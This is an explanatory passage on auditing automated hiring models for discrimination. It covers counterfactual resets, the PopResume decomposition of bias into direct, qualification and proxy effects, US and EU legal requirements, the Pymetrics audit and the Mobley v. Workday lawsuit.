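The shift also defines the correct answers, so its result is less impressive than it looks. Closeness to the cut-off scored 0.883 without using any information about sex, race or age. An auditor who has calculated both scores for each applicant can see which decisions changed without ranking the shifts. For example, Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts finds 55% of the people who would have advanced but for the protected fields. These people account for only 0.9% of decisions, and the auditor could list them all.

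The data were also tabular, with a column for each protected attribute. With a résumé, an auditor would first have to find the words that signal sex, race or age and decide what to replace them with.

Resetting sex, race and age together makes the results harder to interpret. On average, these fields raised men's scores by 7.5 points and lowered women's by 8.0, which Barach takes as evidence that the shifts reproduce the gap between the sexes. But if the reset sets everyone's sex to male, it doesn't change that field for men, so their 7.5 points must come from race or age. The reset changed 8.0% of decisions. Apart from the 0.9% mentioned above, these were people who advanced but would not have after the reset. An auditor should reset each field separately as well as all of them together.

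An itemised explanation can also understate the shift. One woman's score rose by about 38 points after the reset, from 28.1 to 66.3. The explanation attributed −9.8 points to sex, −7.2 to age and −4.5 to race, which total only −21.5. The figures differ because the explanation came from a linear formula that approximates the model, while the shift came from the model itself. If the cut-off were 50, someone who added the 21.5 points back would get 49.6 and wrongly conclude that she would have failed anyway.

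Barach also tried reversing every decision that the protected fields had changed. The impact ratio for sex rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below the four-fifths threshold. Education and working hours, which Barach had classed as merit, also differ between men and women.

### Separating qualifications from proxies

An auditor who finds such a gap needs to know how much of it comes from qualifications and how much from proxies. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, divide the total effect of an applicant's sex or race on a model's score into three parts:

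total effect = direct effect + qualification effect + proxy effect.

The qualification effect passes through education and years of experience, and the proxy effect passes through the applicant's name and home state. The direct effect is what remains when all four are held fixed.

Suppose women score 70 on average. If the model treated them as men without changing their qualifications, names or addresses, they would score 67. Giving them men's typical qualifications would raise this to 69, and then giving them men's names and addresses would raise it to 70. The direct effect of being a man is −3, the qualification effect is +2 and the proxy effect is +1, so the total is zero. The last two effects can depend on which change is made first, so Yu and colleagues average over both orders, as Shapley values do.

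A name swap can't measure the qualification effect, because it keeps the qualifications the same. Yu and colleagues therefore generated 60,884 résumés, for five occupations, on which the groups differ as they do in the population. They took sex, race, age, education and state from a US census survey and estimated experience from a long-running household survey. They chose first names to match the applicant's sex and age, and surnames to match race.

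Four language models and four models that read images scored the résumés from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed 120 cases, one for each combination of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute. The table shows how often they found each pattern, and a case can fit more than one.

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| A direct effect, although the résumé had no photograph and did not state sex or race | 49 of 80 |
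| Direct and indirect effects that cancelled, leaving no clear total | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

Cancellation was uncommon, but an auditor looking only at the total would have missed the bias in those six cases. "No clear total" means that the 95% confidence interval included zero, so a small overall preference could still exist.

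The 49 direct effects are harder to explain. If a résumé doesn't state the applicant's sex, a model can infer it only from something else on the page, such as the name. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models did this and then used the inferred sex. But an effect that starts with the name should belong to the proxy path. The researchers also merged variables with many categories into broader groups to stabilize their estimates. If they merged names this way, some of the names' influence could have ended up in the direct effect.

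Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 pairs of cases. The photographs were computer-generated and could vary in details such as hairstyle and glasses, so the models may not have been reacting to sex alone.

Yu and colleagues have not yet tested their method on models with a known bias planted in one path. The split between the three effects addresses a question that a name swap cannot, but it is less certain than the result of a name swap until someone runs that test.

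### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and business necessity

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means using an apparently neutral practice that puts a protected group at a substantial disadvantage. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, applicants who claim disparate impact must first show a gap in outcomes. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

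| Audit finding | Legal concept it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the name changes decisions in one group's favour | Disparate treatment | Whether the law would hold the employer or the vendor responsible |
| Selection rates differ between groups | Disparate impact | Which practice caused the gap, and whether the job requires it |
| The gap comes from qualifications | Business necessity | Whether those qualifications predict performance in this job |
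| The gap comes from names or addresses | Disparate impact | Whether the feature has any legitimate purpose |

Auditors can use relevance scores to choose what to swap for the first finding, and to identify which feature may have caused the gap for the second. The scores can't show whether a qualification matters for the job.

Developers often try to avoid disparate treatment by leaving protected attributes out of a model's inputs, but the résumé scorers that Peña and colleagues built learned to penalise women even without a gender field. Equal outcomes do not always rule out unlawful discrimination either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a racially balanced final result did not excuse a discriminatory test earlier in the process. Effects that cancel out in a model's final scores could therefore matter legally as well as statistically.

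Yu and colleagues call the proxy path legally impermissible but acknowledge that the line between qualifications and proxies depends on context. An applicant's home state could matter for a job that requires a state licence. Years of experience may reflect earlier discrimination, even though they might seem a clear qualification.

In the EU, a relevance score might help an applicant start a discrimination case. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a hypothetical rejection letter that lists the three features SHAP ranked as most relevant, including "you went to an all-female college". The paper argues that this could support a presumption of discrimination, and the company would then have to prove that its system complied with the law.

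Their second example is a bank that refuses a loan partly because the customer has no real estate loan. Men have historically owned more property than women, so this feature can be a proxy for sex, but a customer who didn't know that would see nothing suspicious in the rejection letter. The number of reasons given also matters. If the all-female college had ranked fourth, the rejected applicant would not have been told about it.

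### What New York and the EU require

New York City's Local Law 144 requires the annual audits described at the start, which measure outcomes through impact ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the auditor to explain a low one or to calculate relevance scores. In the earlier example, an employer using the pass-or-fail screener would have to report a ratio of 0.67. An employer using the screener that adds a point for women would report 1.00, and readers couldn't tell from the figures that the screener relies on sex.

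Employers can face penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Mills also describes a Connecticut law, in force since October 2026, that bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk, so their developers must examine their data for possible biases, keep technical documentation and design the tools so that people can oversee them. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't prescribe an explanation method or an impact ratio. A list of relevance scores might form part of the answer, but the applicant would also need to know how the employer used the model's output.

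The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these high-risk duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as recruitment, until December 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check which timetable is in force. EU data protection law already gives people some rights to an explanation. Fahimi and colleagues cite a 2025 European Court of Justice ruling that fully automated credit assessments must come with meaningful information about the logic involved.

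### The Pymetrics audit

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* describes an audit of Pymetrics, the vendor that assesses candidates through computer games. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues had much better access than most outside researchers get. In the summer of 2020, they examined the company's source code and documentation, along with the data from one completed project, to check whether its standard process ensured that every model had an impact ratio of at least 0.8 before release.

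| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code calculate impact ratios correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models receive demographic data? | No, and they receive no obvious proxies such as zip codes |
| Can a client's biased training data get past the fairness test? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Can an employee release an untested model? | The software allows it, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer make it unlikely |
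| Does filling in missing data distort the test? | Some groups had more missing data than others, but other ways of filling it in barely changed the ratios |

Wilson and colleagues concluded that Pymetrics passed the audit. They did not need LIME or SHAP, because they had the code and training data and the models were interpretable. They could find out whether sex was an input just by reading the code.

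Even so, information about sex remained in the data. Of the 64 measurements from the games, 19 had significantly different distributions for men and women by one statistical test, and 30 by another. These measurements were proxies in the broad sense, and Pymetrics relied on its outcome test to limit their effect. Relevance scores could have shown which of them contributed most to any remaining gap.

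The agreed scope excluded several important issues. The auditors did not assess whether the games measured anything that the jobs required, so a pass is not evidence of business necessity. They did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of sex and ethnicity, such as Black women. They did not audit the company's checks on models already in use. The tests before release used past players who had volunteered their sex and ethnicity, and who may differ from the applicants for a particular job.

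Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, and company staff were among the paper's authors. To protect the audit's independence, Pymetrics paid the university before Wilson and colleagues delivered their findings. They kept their test methods secret from the company and retained the right to publish unfavourable results.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over automated hiring has not yet settled whether the software discriminated. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose platform many employers use to handle applications. According to the court's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers using the platform and was rejected every time. He claims discrimination based on race, age and disability.

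In May 2025 the federal court in San Francisco allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) explains that Mobley had to meet only a low bar at this stage. The court accepted that he had alleged a common policy of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants.

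Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no right to sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive, but the California court let the claim continue. In July 2026 the judge refused to allow an immediate appeal on the question because it would not bring the case closer to an end (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). The judge had also kept the claims under California law because Workday is headquartered there (Hoff, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, 2026).

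More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break it up and to reject broader class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the people who joined. It also says its customers decide which features to switch on and whom to reject. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If the court breaks up the collective, applicants would have to pursue their age claims individually.

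Workday also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because people who join such a lawsuit are likely to have had many rejections whatever software the employer used. A better test would compare the selection rates of all older and younger applicants at each employer before and after it switched the feature on.

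That comparison requires the applicants' ages. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include age, so their expert did not analyse age and offered no opinion on what caused the rejections. A Local Law 144 audit would not have supplied the missing analysis, because it covers only sex, race and ethnicity. An expert with access to the features and each employer's settings could change graduation dates and other signs of age on real applications and rescore them. The expert would also need records of which applications the software had scored and how recruiters had used the results.
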